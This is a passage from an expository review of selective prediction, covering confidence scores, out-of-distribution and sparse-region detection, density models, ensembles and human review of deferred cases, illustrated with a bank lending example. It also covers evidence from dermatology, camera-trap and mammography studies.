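| Tissue slides, subclass shift | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| ImageNet photographs, new subclasses | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| House numbers, new digits | 14.7% | 12.4% |

Softmax scores, sometimes averaged over randomised runs of the network, were best or close to best in every test except those with new classes. That exception doesn't apply to the retired applicant, who will either repay or default.

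Jaeger and colleagues also found that limited numerical precision can cause different high confidence scores to be rounded to exactly 1, so a threshold can't separate those inputs. They measured the effect for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Switching from 64-bit to the usual 32-bit numbers reduced it from 0.95 to 0.86.

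*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. None consistently beat softmax. One alternative, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class, did much worse on two datasets, where the network's features separated the classes less clearly. Softmax had an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most it still missed many errors when allowed to flag 20% of the correct predictions. These tests covered errors on familiar types of image, so they provide little evidence about sparse regions.

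Newer benchmarks give similar results. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 19 existing scores on five networks under 77 shifts each, including corruptions, drawings and naturally difficult photographs. For one vision transformer, softmax had an average AUROC of 0.854. Distance to the nearest training images scored 0.494, no better than guessing, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.423.

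Their explanation for what softmax misses applies to the bank. A small change in a network's features affects confidence only if the change has a component in one direction. The transformer has 768 feature dimensions, so small changes in the other 767 don't affect confidence. The retired applicant has the same score as the ordinary borrower at (0.5, 0.5) because they differ only in the direction that doesn't affect the classifier's confidence.

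Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, combines softmax with a measure of how typical the input is of its predicted class. It removes the main directions of variation from the features, because those mostly repeat what softmax measures, and then calculates the distance to training images of the predicted class in the remaining dimensions. CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 tests, though the gains were usually small. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for the transformer above and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the weakest network. The gains were largest on natural shifts, which suggests that support adds some information where unfamiliar inputs are realistic. CANARY can't catch an input that looks typical of the wrong class. For example, if a network's features recorded only colour, a white dog would look like a typical cat.

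Another approach is to change the input slightly and check whether the answer stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tried this with six mild changes, such as a small rotation or blur. On clean images, it detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of models, and for one family it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. It did better than softmax when noise had made confidence misleading, but not on types of shift missing from its training. It also wouldn't help with the retired applicant, because with the weights (3, 3), small changes to her savings or income leave the answer at "repay" whether or not it is right.

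Confidence did much worse in one recent test on data other than images. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) reports how well different scores detected changes in operating conditions from fault-diagnosis data. Across 12 changes, classifier confidence had an average AUROC of 0.528, and distance to learned prototypes had 0.666. The distance score was also unreliable, because detecting 95% of the shifted cases meant flagging 72% of the ordinary ones. But a classifier can still be right under new conditions, so confidence might have been better at finding errors than at detecting these changes.

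### Why softmax confidence often works

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) explain why confidence is often lower for unfamiliar images even though the softmax formula does not measure familiarity. They argue that diagrams with two features are misleading because a deep network transforms its inputs before applying softmax. Training builds filters that respond to the distinguishing parts of each class, such as the loops and strokes of digits. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these parts, or combines them in unusual ways, so it produces a weak or mixed signal.

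How the classes are arranged in the last layer also matters. Training tends to spread their directions evenly, so a signal has to be strong and point close to one of them to get high confidence. Pearce and colleagues summarise this for K classes as

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−m·(1/(K − 1) + c)))

where m is the strength of the signal and c is the cosine of the angle between the signal and the nearest class direction. With ten classes, a signal of strength 10 that matches a class exactly (c = 1) has a confidence of 99.99%. If the strength is 5 and c is 0.5, confidence falls to 70%.

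In a test of the filtering effect, a network trained on tiny black-and-white digits classified about 100 million random patterns. The patterns given the highest confidence were noisy, but all had features resembling digits.

In another test, Pearce and colleagues trained each network on one of five image datasets and tried to distinguish that dataset's images from those of the other four. A softmax-based score had an average AUROC of 0.884, and a density estimate based on the network's last-layer features had 0.926. They attribute most of the remaining errors to feature overlap, where a network gives familiar and unfamiliar images nearly the same internal representation. Networks trained on ImageNet and then adapted to a new task had much less overlap, and their softmax-based score averaged 0.995.

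This is a good defence of softmax for images, but it doesn't extend easily to the bank. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that confidence fails in simple, low-dimensional problems, where there are few features to extract. They tested only unrelated image datasets and warn that softmax may be less effective on other kinds of unfamiliar input. The bank's classifier has learned to associate large savings, such as the retired applicant's, with repayment. Because its weights are (3, 3), it uses only the sum of savings and income, and her sum is the same as an ordinary borrower's. This is an extreme case of feature overlap, so even a density estimate based on that sum would accept her.

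### What benchmark averages leave out

Much of the apparent conflict comes from averaging. Suppose a test set has 1,000 errors, ten of them on rare combinations. Softmax has an AUROC of 0.86 on the other 990 but gives those ten higher confidence than any correct answer, so its overall AUROC is 0.99 × 0.86 + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 0.851. A second score ranks all ten below every correct answer but has an AUROC of 0.84 on the rest, so its overall AUROC is 0.99 × 0.84 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.842. Softmax ranks first on the benchmark, although the second score is far better on the cases that concern Varshney. Attenberg and colleagues paid workers to look for those cases.

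Averaging doesn't explain everything, because some of Jaeger and colleagues' tests consist entirely of unfamiliar images. Softmax still beat the distance measure on new subclasses. Shin and Kim also found that softmax ranked errors much better than chance under most shifts. So "fairly meaningless" is too strong for images. An image can be unlike any training image as a whole and still contain familiar parts that point to the right class.

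Even there, confidence scores can rank answers well and still be far too high. For the vision transformer on ImageNet photographs, softmax's average selective risk was 0.19% on ordinary images and 10.5% on new subclasses, about 55 times as high. A threshold that works on ordinary images could let through many more errors on unfamiliar ones. This matters for Chow's rule because it compares the probability itself with the cost of a review.

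### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test, like Gu and Easwaran's, would compare cases with equal confidence but different data support, and it would also include truly isolated cases. It would start with a large dataset in which many combinations of features are common and every outcome is known. Before training any model, the researchers would choose some combinations at random and keep only 0, 3, 30 or 300 examples of each in the training data. They would then train several kinds of classifier and test them on the examples they had removed.

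If confidence is enough, predictions with 95% confidence should be wrong about 5% of the time at every level of support. If Varshney is right, the error rate should rise as support falls, and with no examples, higher confidence should no longer mean fewer errors. A test would need about 430 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. Searches for confident errors look only where the classifier is likely to fail, and choosing combinations at random avoids this problem.

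Combinations that researchers remove may still differ from those that are naturally rare. People with small incomes and large savings may be rare in the bank's records because most of them don't need to borrow, and those who do apply may be in unusual difficulty. The bank would therefore also need outcomes for naturally rare applicants, perhaps from a lender in a retirement town.

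## Can a system tell that an input lies in a sparse region?

Varshney advises sending rare combinations to a person, which requires a way to recognise them. Researchers who remove examples from a training set know which combinations they have made rare, but a deployed system has no list of rare combinations to check inputs against.

### Nearly every input is new

Suppose the bank records 20 features and sorts each into five ranges. For the last column of the table, suppose also that the bank has 100,000 past loans, spread evenly over the possible combinations of ranges.

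| Features considered together | Possible combinations of values | Combinations each applicant has | Average past loans per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 190 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 1,140 | 800 |
| 6 | 606 million | 38,760 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 1 | about a billionth |

Whether an applicant is rare depends on which features the bank considers together. Nearly every applicant has a full combination of feature values that the bank has never seen, and most of these combinations are harmless. For example, an applicant who differs from a past borrower only in the month of application probably has the same chance of repaying. With six features, the average number of past borrowers per combination is already far below the minimum of 30 that Asudeh and colleagues suggest. Checking only pairs of features avoids this problem, but it misses cases where three values are common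 in pairs but never occur all together.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with pictures of 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are as many dogs as cats, each breed of dog is on average 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. A check based on breed would flag almost every dog, which is useless if the aim is to detect other animals. A check based on species would work better, but the designer has to know the aim to choose it.

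Distance has a similar problem. If d features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random borrowers averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). The retired applicant's combination of savings and income adds 4.5 to her squared distance from every typical borrower. With those two features alone, the increase is easy to notice. If the bank adds 998 unrelated features, squared distances average about 2,000 with a standard deviation of 89, so an extra 4.5 is too small to notice.

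Mahalanobis distance works better because it accounts for how closely savings and income usually match. With 1,000 features, her squared distance is about 1,223, which is about 5 standard deviations above the average of 1,000, so she still stands out. With 10,000 features, she is only 1.6 standard deviations above the average. These figures assume that the bank knows every correlation exactly, but with 1,000 features it would have to estimate about 500,000 of them.

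A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so engineers usually measure distance between a network's learned features instead of between pixel values. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out that an image can be close to the others in its pixels but far from them in its learned features. They treat choosing a distance measure and choosing a threshold as separate difficulties.

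### What a classifier's features leave out

A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and these may not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because nothing in its training required it to tell them apart. The dogs therefore lay in a dense region of the feature space, even though the training pictures included none. Mahalanobis distance in that space detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

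Three classes is an extreme case, so the researchers also tested four networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images showed objects from other classes (a set called ImageNet-OOD), textures, or plants and animals.

Li and colleagues first tested whether the features contained enough information to detect unfamiliar images. They trained a linear classifier, which they called an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Although the oracle had examples of unfamiliar images, which a real detector would lack, it could not fully separate the two kinds on the difficult sets. They treat its remaining error as a limit on every method that uses those features. That claim is slightly too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better.

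They then tested how much of the available information Mahalanobis distance uses. They found the main directions in which the features of familiar and unfamiliar images varied, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The features contained most of the useful information, but irrelevant directions had obscured it, as the 998 unrelated features do in the example of the retired applicant.

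The 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals. A designer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't choose the right directions in advance. At the bank, checking the gap between savings and income would identify the retired applicant but miss someone with ordinary finances and fourteen employers in one year.

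Dietterich and Guyer proposed a related explanation in 2022, the familiarity hypothesis. According to *COSTARR* (2025), it holds that methods based on a classifier's scores reject unfamiliar inputs when familiar features are missing, but fail when unexpected features are present. A picture of a blank wall gets low scores for every class because it has no fur, wheels or wings. But a classifier trained on cats and not dogs may give a dog a high score for "cat", because the two have similar fur and ears and the dog's longer muzzle may not affect the scores.

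*COSTARR* attributes this failure to the last layer of the network, where weights close to zero suppress features that don't help to identify a class. The bank's weights of (3, 3) likewise suppress the gap between savings and income. *COSTARR* proposes combining the features before and after this weighting. This can work only if the earlier layers represent the difference, which they barely did in the experiment with dogs.

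### Outlier examples and larger networks

One response is to train the classifier to be uncertain about some unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues tried this, the classifier got better at detecting most sets of new classes, but not handwritten digits. The training also reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the classes it knew. A bank that trained its classifier this way could get fewer correct answers about applicants who are only slightly unusual.

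Adding a class for "anything else" had a similar weakness. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which look more like porcupines than cups.

Larger networks did better but did not solve the problem. With a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a ResNet-50 also accepted 77% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The largest network, trained on a huge collection of internet images, accepted 56%. Even with that network's features, the oracle had an error of over 5%, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every network size.

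Some of the improvement with scale may come from pretraining on similar images. Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD was drawn from were much better at detecting its images, while their ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The test images no longer lay in a sparse region for these networks.

These experiments measure whether a detector can recognise inputs from a different source, not whether it can find sparse regions or errors. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted about 95% of pairs based on image captions. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but the caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so accepting them may often be right.

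Gillis and Trappenberg judge distance-based methods more favourably. They rank networks with a built-in measure of distance or density among the best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and say these networks need much less computation than an ensemble. Both assessments can be right, because a method can do well on standard benchmarks and still miss a kind of input that the benchmarks don't include.

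### Why density models fail

A designer can avoid relying on the classifier's features by training a separate model of the inputs. Generative models learn to assign high density to data like their training examples, so a low density should indicate an unfamiliar input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* by training a model called Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464 bits per dimension and pictures of house numbers scored 2.389. A lower score means a higher density, so the model assigned higher density to the unfamiliar pictures.

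The model therefore assigned a higher density to the house numbers than to the kind of picture it was trained on. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the average density was about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. A threshold that rejected low-density inputs would reject the animals before the house numbers. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher densities to the house numbers, though a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10.

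Nalisnick and colleagues trace much of the effect to how much the pixels vary. Suppose a model treats 3,072 pixel values as independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An image whose values vary only half as much lies closer to the centre, and its density is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical training image. Density is highest at the centre, but the region around it is so small that almost no real image lies there.

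This suggests using a typicality test, which accepts only inputs whose density is close to the usual value. It would reject an image at the centre. But Li and colleagues point out that whether an input is typical also depends on what one measures. An image at the centre has an atypical distance from the centre but a typical average pixel value.

A better model wouldn't remove the difficulty. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that density depends on how one writes down the data, even when the model is exactly right. If a function f converts each value x into a new value f(x), then

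density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is the rate at which f stretches the scale at x. With several features, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives takes the place of f′(x).

The choice of scale affects which inputs count as sparse, even with one feature. Suppose the logarithm of borrowers' savings follows a bell curve centred on $10,000. On the logarithmic scale, savings of $1,000 and $100,000 are equally far from the centre and have the same density. In dollars, the density at $1,000 is 100 times as high. A density threshold set in dollars could therefore reject the richer borrower and accept the poorer one, while a threshold on the logarithmic scale would treat them alike.

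Le Lan and Dinh also show that, under weak conditions, one can rewrite any data so that the density is the same everywhere. The bank could replace each borrower's savings with their percentile, and each borrower's income with its percentile among people with the same savings. The retired applicant would then be near one corner of a square, where the density is the same as everywhere else. Her records would contain the same information as before, but no density threshold could separate her from the other applicants.

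*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives another two-dimensional example, in which a change of variables moves the anomalies to where the ordinary data are densest. A change of variables doesn't affect the ratio of two densities, because the stretching factor cancels. The rule Narasimhan and colleagues derived uses such a ratio, but it requires an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

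### Large models that rarely disagree

Disagreement between models can help identify sparse regions without a measure of distance or density, but it can shrink as the models get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, sorted them into groups and averaged the predictions within each group. With larger groups, the averages disagreed less, and their disagreement was worse at detecting images of house numbers, which CIFAR-10 does not contain. The drop in AUROC was modest, but large enough to cancel disagreement's usual advantage over softmax confidence.

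For the retired applicant, for example, the mutual information was 0.83 bits when the models had weights (3, 3), (6, 0) and (0, 6). If each model instead averages over all three pairs of weights, every model gives her 65% and the mutual information is zero. A rejector based on mutual information would then accept her, though Chow's rule would still reject her.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave internally like an average of many smaller ones. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, making the networks up to 64 times wider reduced disagreement, even on pictures of clothes and house numbers. Yet the AUROC for detecting clothes rose slightly, and the networks still tended to disagree more about clothes than about digits. Because disagreement fell on both, a threshold chosen for small networks would fail on large ones, but a new one could work. Kirsch also cites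 Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection became much worse in similar ensembles trained on the harder images of CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues make a more general argument against this approach. With unlimited training data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights, so all disagreement disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their example, a network with a Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training data grew. They did not measure this for an ensemble of separately trained networks.

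The argument holds only if more data would determine every weight. If each of the bank's borrowers had savings exactly equal to their income, a billion records would leave w1 as uncertain as before, and plausible models would still give different predictions for the retired applicant.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo partly defend ensembles in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026). They split a language model's avoidable error into a visible part, which averaging several models removes, and an invisible part, which remains. In their fitted curves, making the models ten times larger reduces the visible part by about 17% to 37% and the invisible part by about 32% to 53%. Disagreement between the models shrinks, but it accounts for a growing share of their avoidable error. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is.

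Disagreement was also higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, as expected if disagreement responds to unfamiliar inputs. But it can't reveal errors that all the models share. Ensembles that take less compute to train also miss much of the error that disagreement could otherwise reveal. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that models which share the first half of their training show about 63% less disagreement than fully independent models.

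### Language models that repeat their mistakes

With a single language model, a common substitute for an ensemble is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 22,267 factual questions, using five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a version trained further to follow instructions.

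The further training multiplied the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence by 10 to 35. These errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had 10 to 10,000 views a month. Questions about such subjects are probably the closest equivalent in text to a sparse region, although page views only roughly indicate how often a subject appeared in training.

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers differ, had an AUROC of 0.78 at separating right from wrong answers in the base models. In the instruction-trained models it had 0.51, no better than guessing. When the researchers asked again, the models gave the same invented answer for 68.4% of the confident errors. For two of the models, they also compared several signals using only answers with at least 95% confidence:

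| Signal | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the final layer | 0.686 | 0.732 |

The last signal, entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. It was the best signal in this comparison but still weak. Rejecting the 20% of Qwen's confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy among the accepted answers from 73.8% to 79.3%.

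The figures for agreement need confirmation. The paper also reports that agreement caught 95% of Qwen's errors with no false alarms. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.95, so this result and the reported AUROC can't both be right. Zhang and colleagues found that semantic entropy was good at choosing which questions to decline, but they tested it on all questions. Restricting the test to confident answers removes many of the errors that are easiest to detect.

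The models' internal activity contained more information. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden layers of versions of Mistral-7B to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones, with AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.82. However, the classifiers learned from 4,000 answers already marked right or wrong. A designer would need similar examples, and errors on a new kind of question might look different.

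### Where a support check is practical

Defenders of support checks can reply that most of these failures involve images or text. For tabular data, a lending expert could pick six features that matter together, giving 15 pairs to check. If one applicant in a thousand had a rare combination of values for each pair, as assumed earlier, the bank would flag about 1.5% of applicants, compared with 54% when it checked 780 pairs.

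Counting also avoids the problem with density, because the number of past borrowers with savings above $100,000 and an income below $20,000 is the same whether the bank records dollars or logarithms. The bank still has to choose the cutoffs. Using few features leaves few enough such choices for an expert to examine and defend, though Le Lan and Dinh's example with one feature shows that it doesn't remove the need for them.

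A check is also practical when a system has a defined operating domain, the conditions its designers intended it for. A sleep-stage classifier trained on adults could reject anyone under 18. That would catch every child whose age is recorded correctly, without measuring how unusual the recording is. It would miss an adult with a sleep disorder that no one in the training data had, unless the developers had thought to ask about it.

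In a convincing test for images and text, one team would fix its detector and threshold before other teams chose the unfamiliar inputs. These would include new classes, rare versions of known ones and new combinations of common features, such as white dogs. The other teams would also train an oracle on each kind of input, using both linear and curved boundaries. If the fixed detector came close to the oracle on nearly every kind, automatic checks for sparse regions would be practical. If only the oracle did well, designers would still need to know in advance what to look for. If both failed, the network's features would lack the necessary information, and changing the distance measure wouldn't help.

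For a language model whose training text is public, researchers could count how often each fact appears in that text. They could then compare answers the model gives with equal confidence to test whether a proposed signal identifies the rarely mentioned facts, and whether the model is wrong about those facts more often.

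## Do people decide these cases better?

Sending rejected cases to people reduces errors only if people get more of them right than the classifier would have. Studies often merge three questions: whether people are accurate on rejected cases, whether they are accurate on the rare ones, and whether they are more accurate on those than the model. Suppose the bank's classifier rejects 100 applications, 90 because the outcome is hard to predict and 10 because the bank has had hardly any similar borrowers. The loan officers decide 63 of the 90 and 5 of the 10 correctly, while the classifier would have got 54 and 6 right. The totals, 68 to 60, show that the officers do better overall but not that they do slightly worse on the rare cases.

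### What people can add

A loan officer may know things that aren't in the bank's records, such as that a state pension continues through a recession, and can ask the applicant for missing facts. People can also notice that a case fits none of the available categories. If an applicant entered a monthly pension in the box for yearly income, the right response is to correct the form rather than to choose "repay" or "default".

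The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs public contests for programs that diagnose skin lesions, tested this last ability in 2019. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. Teams received 25,331 training images from eight disease categories. The test images included a ninth group, mostly scars and benign inflammatory conditions, which the programs had to label as belonging to none of the eight. This group made up 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*.

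Eighteen dermatologists practised on 90 training images and then classified a selection of the test images. The table shows the share of each category that they and the algorithms labelled correctly:

| Category | Dermatologists | All algorithms, average | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
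| Dermatofibroma | 50% | 33% | 73% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Moles | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Vascular lesions | 83% | 46% | 79% |
| Not in the training data | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The top three algorithms beat the dermatologists on five of the eight trained categories but almost never recognised an untrained one. The dermatologists did better on images from untrained categories but were still wrong about three quarters of the time.

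The scoring may have widened the gap. The contest ranked algorithms by their average accuracy over the nine categories, so ignoring the ninth lowered a team's score by at most 11 percentage points, while flagging too many images as unknown would have lowered its accuracy in the other eight. But the dermatologists also had a higher AUROC for the untrained group, and that measure doesn't depend on how readily an algorithm flags an image.

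The 26% may understate how useful the dermatologists would be in a clinic. The study counts any wrong label as an error, although mistaking a scar for a harmless keratosis matters much less than mistaking it for cancer. The 25 best algorithms labelled 47% of the untrained images as malignant, which could lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

These images were also unfamiliar only to the algorithms, since eczema and psoriasis are common diseases that any practising dermatologist has seen many times. The contest therefore supports manual review where the person has experience that the training data lack. A loan officer who used to work in a retirement town has that kind of advantage with the retired applicant, but one who learned the job with the same borrowers the classifier was trained on does not.

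The algorithms date from 2019, and the newer studies don't show whether the gap persists. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* tests a newer classifier on the same images but leaves out the untrained group. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, medical experts did better than a language model on all four parts of a diagnostic task. However, the researchers chose the 200 cases at random, not for rarity, and built their system on LLaMA-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. A current general-purpose model was probably trained on many pictures of eczema, so the dermatologists' advantage on these images could shrink or disappear, though other cases would still be rare in its training data.

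### Experts have gaps too

If one applicant in a thousand is like the retired woman, an officer who decides 2,000 applications a year will see only about 20 such applicants in ten years, and may never learn how most of their loans ended. The officer's experience with ordinary borrowers may not help much, because the officer would have to extrapolate from them, as the classifier does.

People also tend to miss things they rarely encounter. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a target object in cluttered images. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reject option could reduce this effect, because it collects unusual cases in one queue, where the reviewer expects them. But if the classifier would have been right about most of the rejected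 cases, its errors are still fairly rare in that queue, and a reviewer may start approving whatever looks normal.

Lisanne Bainbridge described another problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms. When automation takes over the routine work, people step in only when something goes wrong, so they have had less practice just when they need more skill. At the bank, officers who saw only the applications the classifier referred to them would gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like, and would find it harder to judge whether an odd one is worrying.

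Accuracy also varies between reviewers and tasks. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of systems that clear some X-rays without a radiologist, reports that radiologists detect between 53.6% and 95.5% of abnormalities, depending on their experience and the disease. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better than the model at diagnosing advanced liver scarring but worse at diagnosing the early stages.

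### People and models can find the same cases hard

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured how well people decide cases that a model has deferred. The model looks for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, and defers when its score falls in a middle range. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. Its accuracy was 97.8% on the other images but only 57.7% on those it deferred.

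The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 deferred images. They chose the images so that the model was right about exactly half. Each participant saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both the note and the prediction.

With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. They were right on about 66% of the images the model got right and about 50% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. So for every 100 images, they corrected about 25 of the model's 50 errors but got about 17 of its 50 correct answers wrong.

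That gain of eight points depends on the even split. If we apply the same two rates to all the images the model deferred, people would be right about 60% of the time and the model 57.7%. A gain of about two points wouldn't justify a review that costs a tenth as much as an error. Assuming a perfect reviewer, as Muric and Minton do in their calculations, would give a gain of over 40 points.

These images were ambiguous rather than rare. Many show an animal that is far away, camouflaged or partly out of the frame, so a person looking at the same image can add little. The participants were also not specialists, but two experts on the Serengeti images took the same test, and they too did better when told that the model had deferred.

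### How the deferral message changes the decision

In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, the message alone affected accuracy:

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| Both conditions with the deferral note, averaged | 60.4% |
| Both conditions with the model's prediction, averaged | 57.8% |

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction did more harm than good. Seeing it without the note raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right, but when the model was wrong, it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. People already agreed with most of the correct predictions, so the incorrect ones could change more of their answers.

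A classifier's answer can help a reviewer when the classifier is usually right, but a good reject option selects the cases where its answers are least reliable. This is a good reason to hide the answer from whoever reviews a rejected case. The reject option has achieved little if a loan officer sees "95% likely to repay" beside a retired applicant's name.

People may not decide as they would have without the system, even when its answer is hidden. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians read descriptions of real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, and chose treatments for three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

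Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either all the model's predictions or only some. For the second group, the system replaced every wrong prediction, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the predictions that the system would withhold:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
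|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the rise in unneeded treatment, but out of every 100 needed treatments, clinicians still missed 11 more than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Diseases with a displayed prediction may also have come to mind more easily.

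Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that training might help. But the comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group included more physicians. All the clinicians treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice could also explain some of the difference between the columns.

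The results of the two experiments can both be right, because predictions were withheld in different ways. Bondi and colleagues' model deferred on the whole image, while the clinicians saw predictions for some diseases and none for others. The bank makes one prediction per applicant, so its case is closer to the camera images. Even so, an officer could take "no answer" as a warning about the applicant and refuse her. The message should therefore give the actual reason, for example that the bank has lent to only three people with similar finances.

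Neither experiment chose cases because they were rare. Jabbour and colleagues decided which predictions to withhold by checking them against the known diagnoses, which no real system can do. This let them study the effect of the message separately from the quality of the rejector.

### Evidence from screening

Breast screening provides the largest studies of dividing cases between AI and people. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that uses past cases to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each confidence score. CoDoC defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where they are more likely to be right.

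The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC detected about the same share of cancers (68.3% versus 67.6%) and correctly cleared 96.9% of healthy women instead of 96.1%. The paper reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, but these figures imply about 20%. CoDoC also cut the radiologists' workload by two thirds.

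Dvijotham and colleagues calculated these results from decisions that radiologists had already made without CoDoC. The results therefore rest on the assumption that radiologists would decide the same way after a deferral, which Jabbour and colleagues found unreliable. Google DeepMind (2023) itself describes the settings as "hypothetical".

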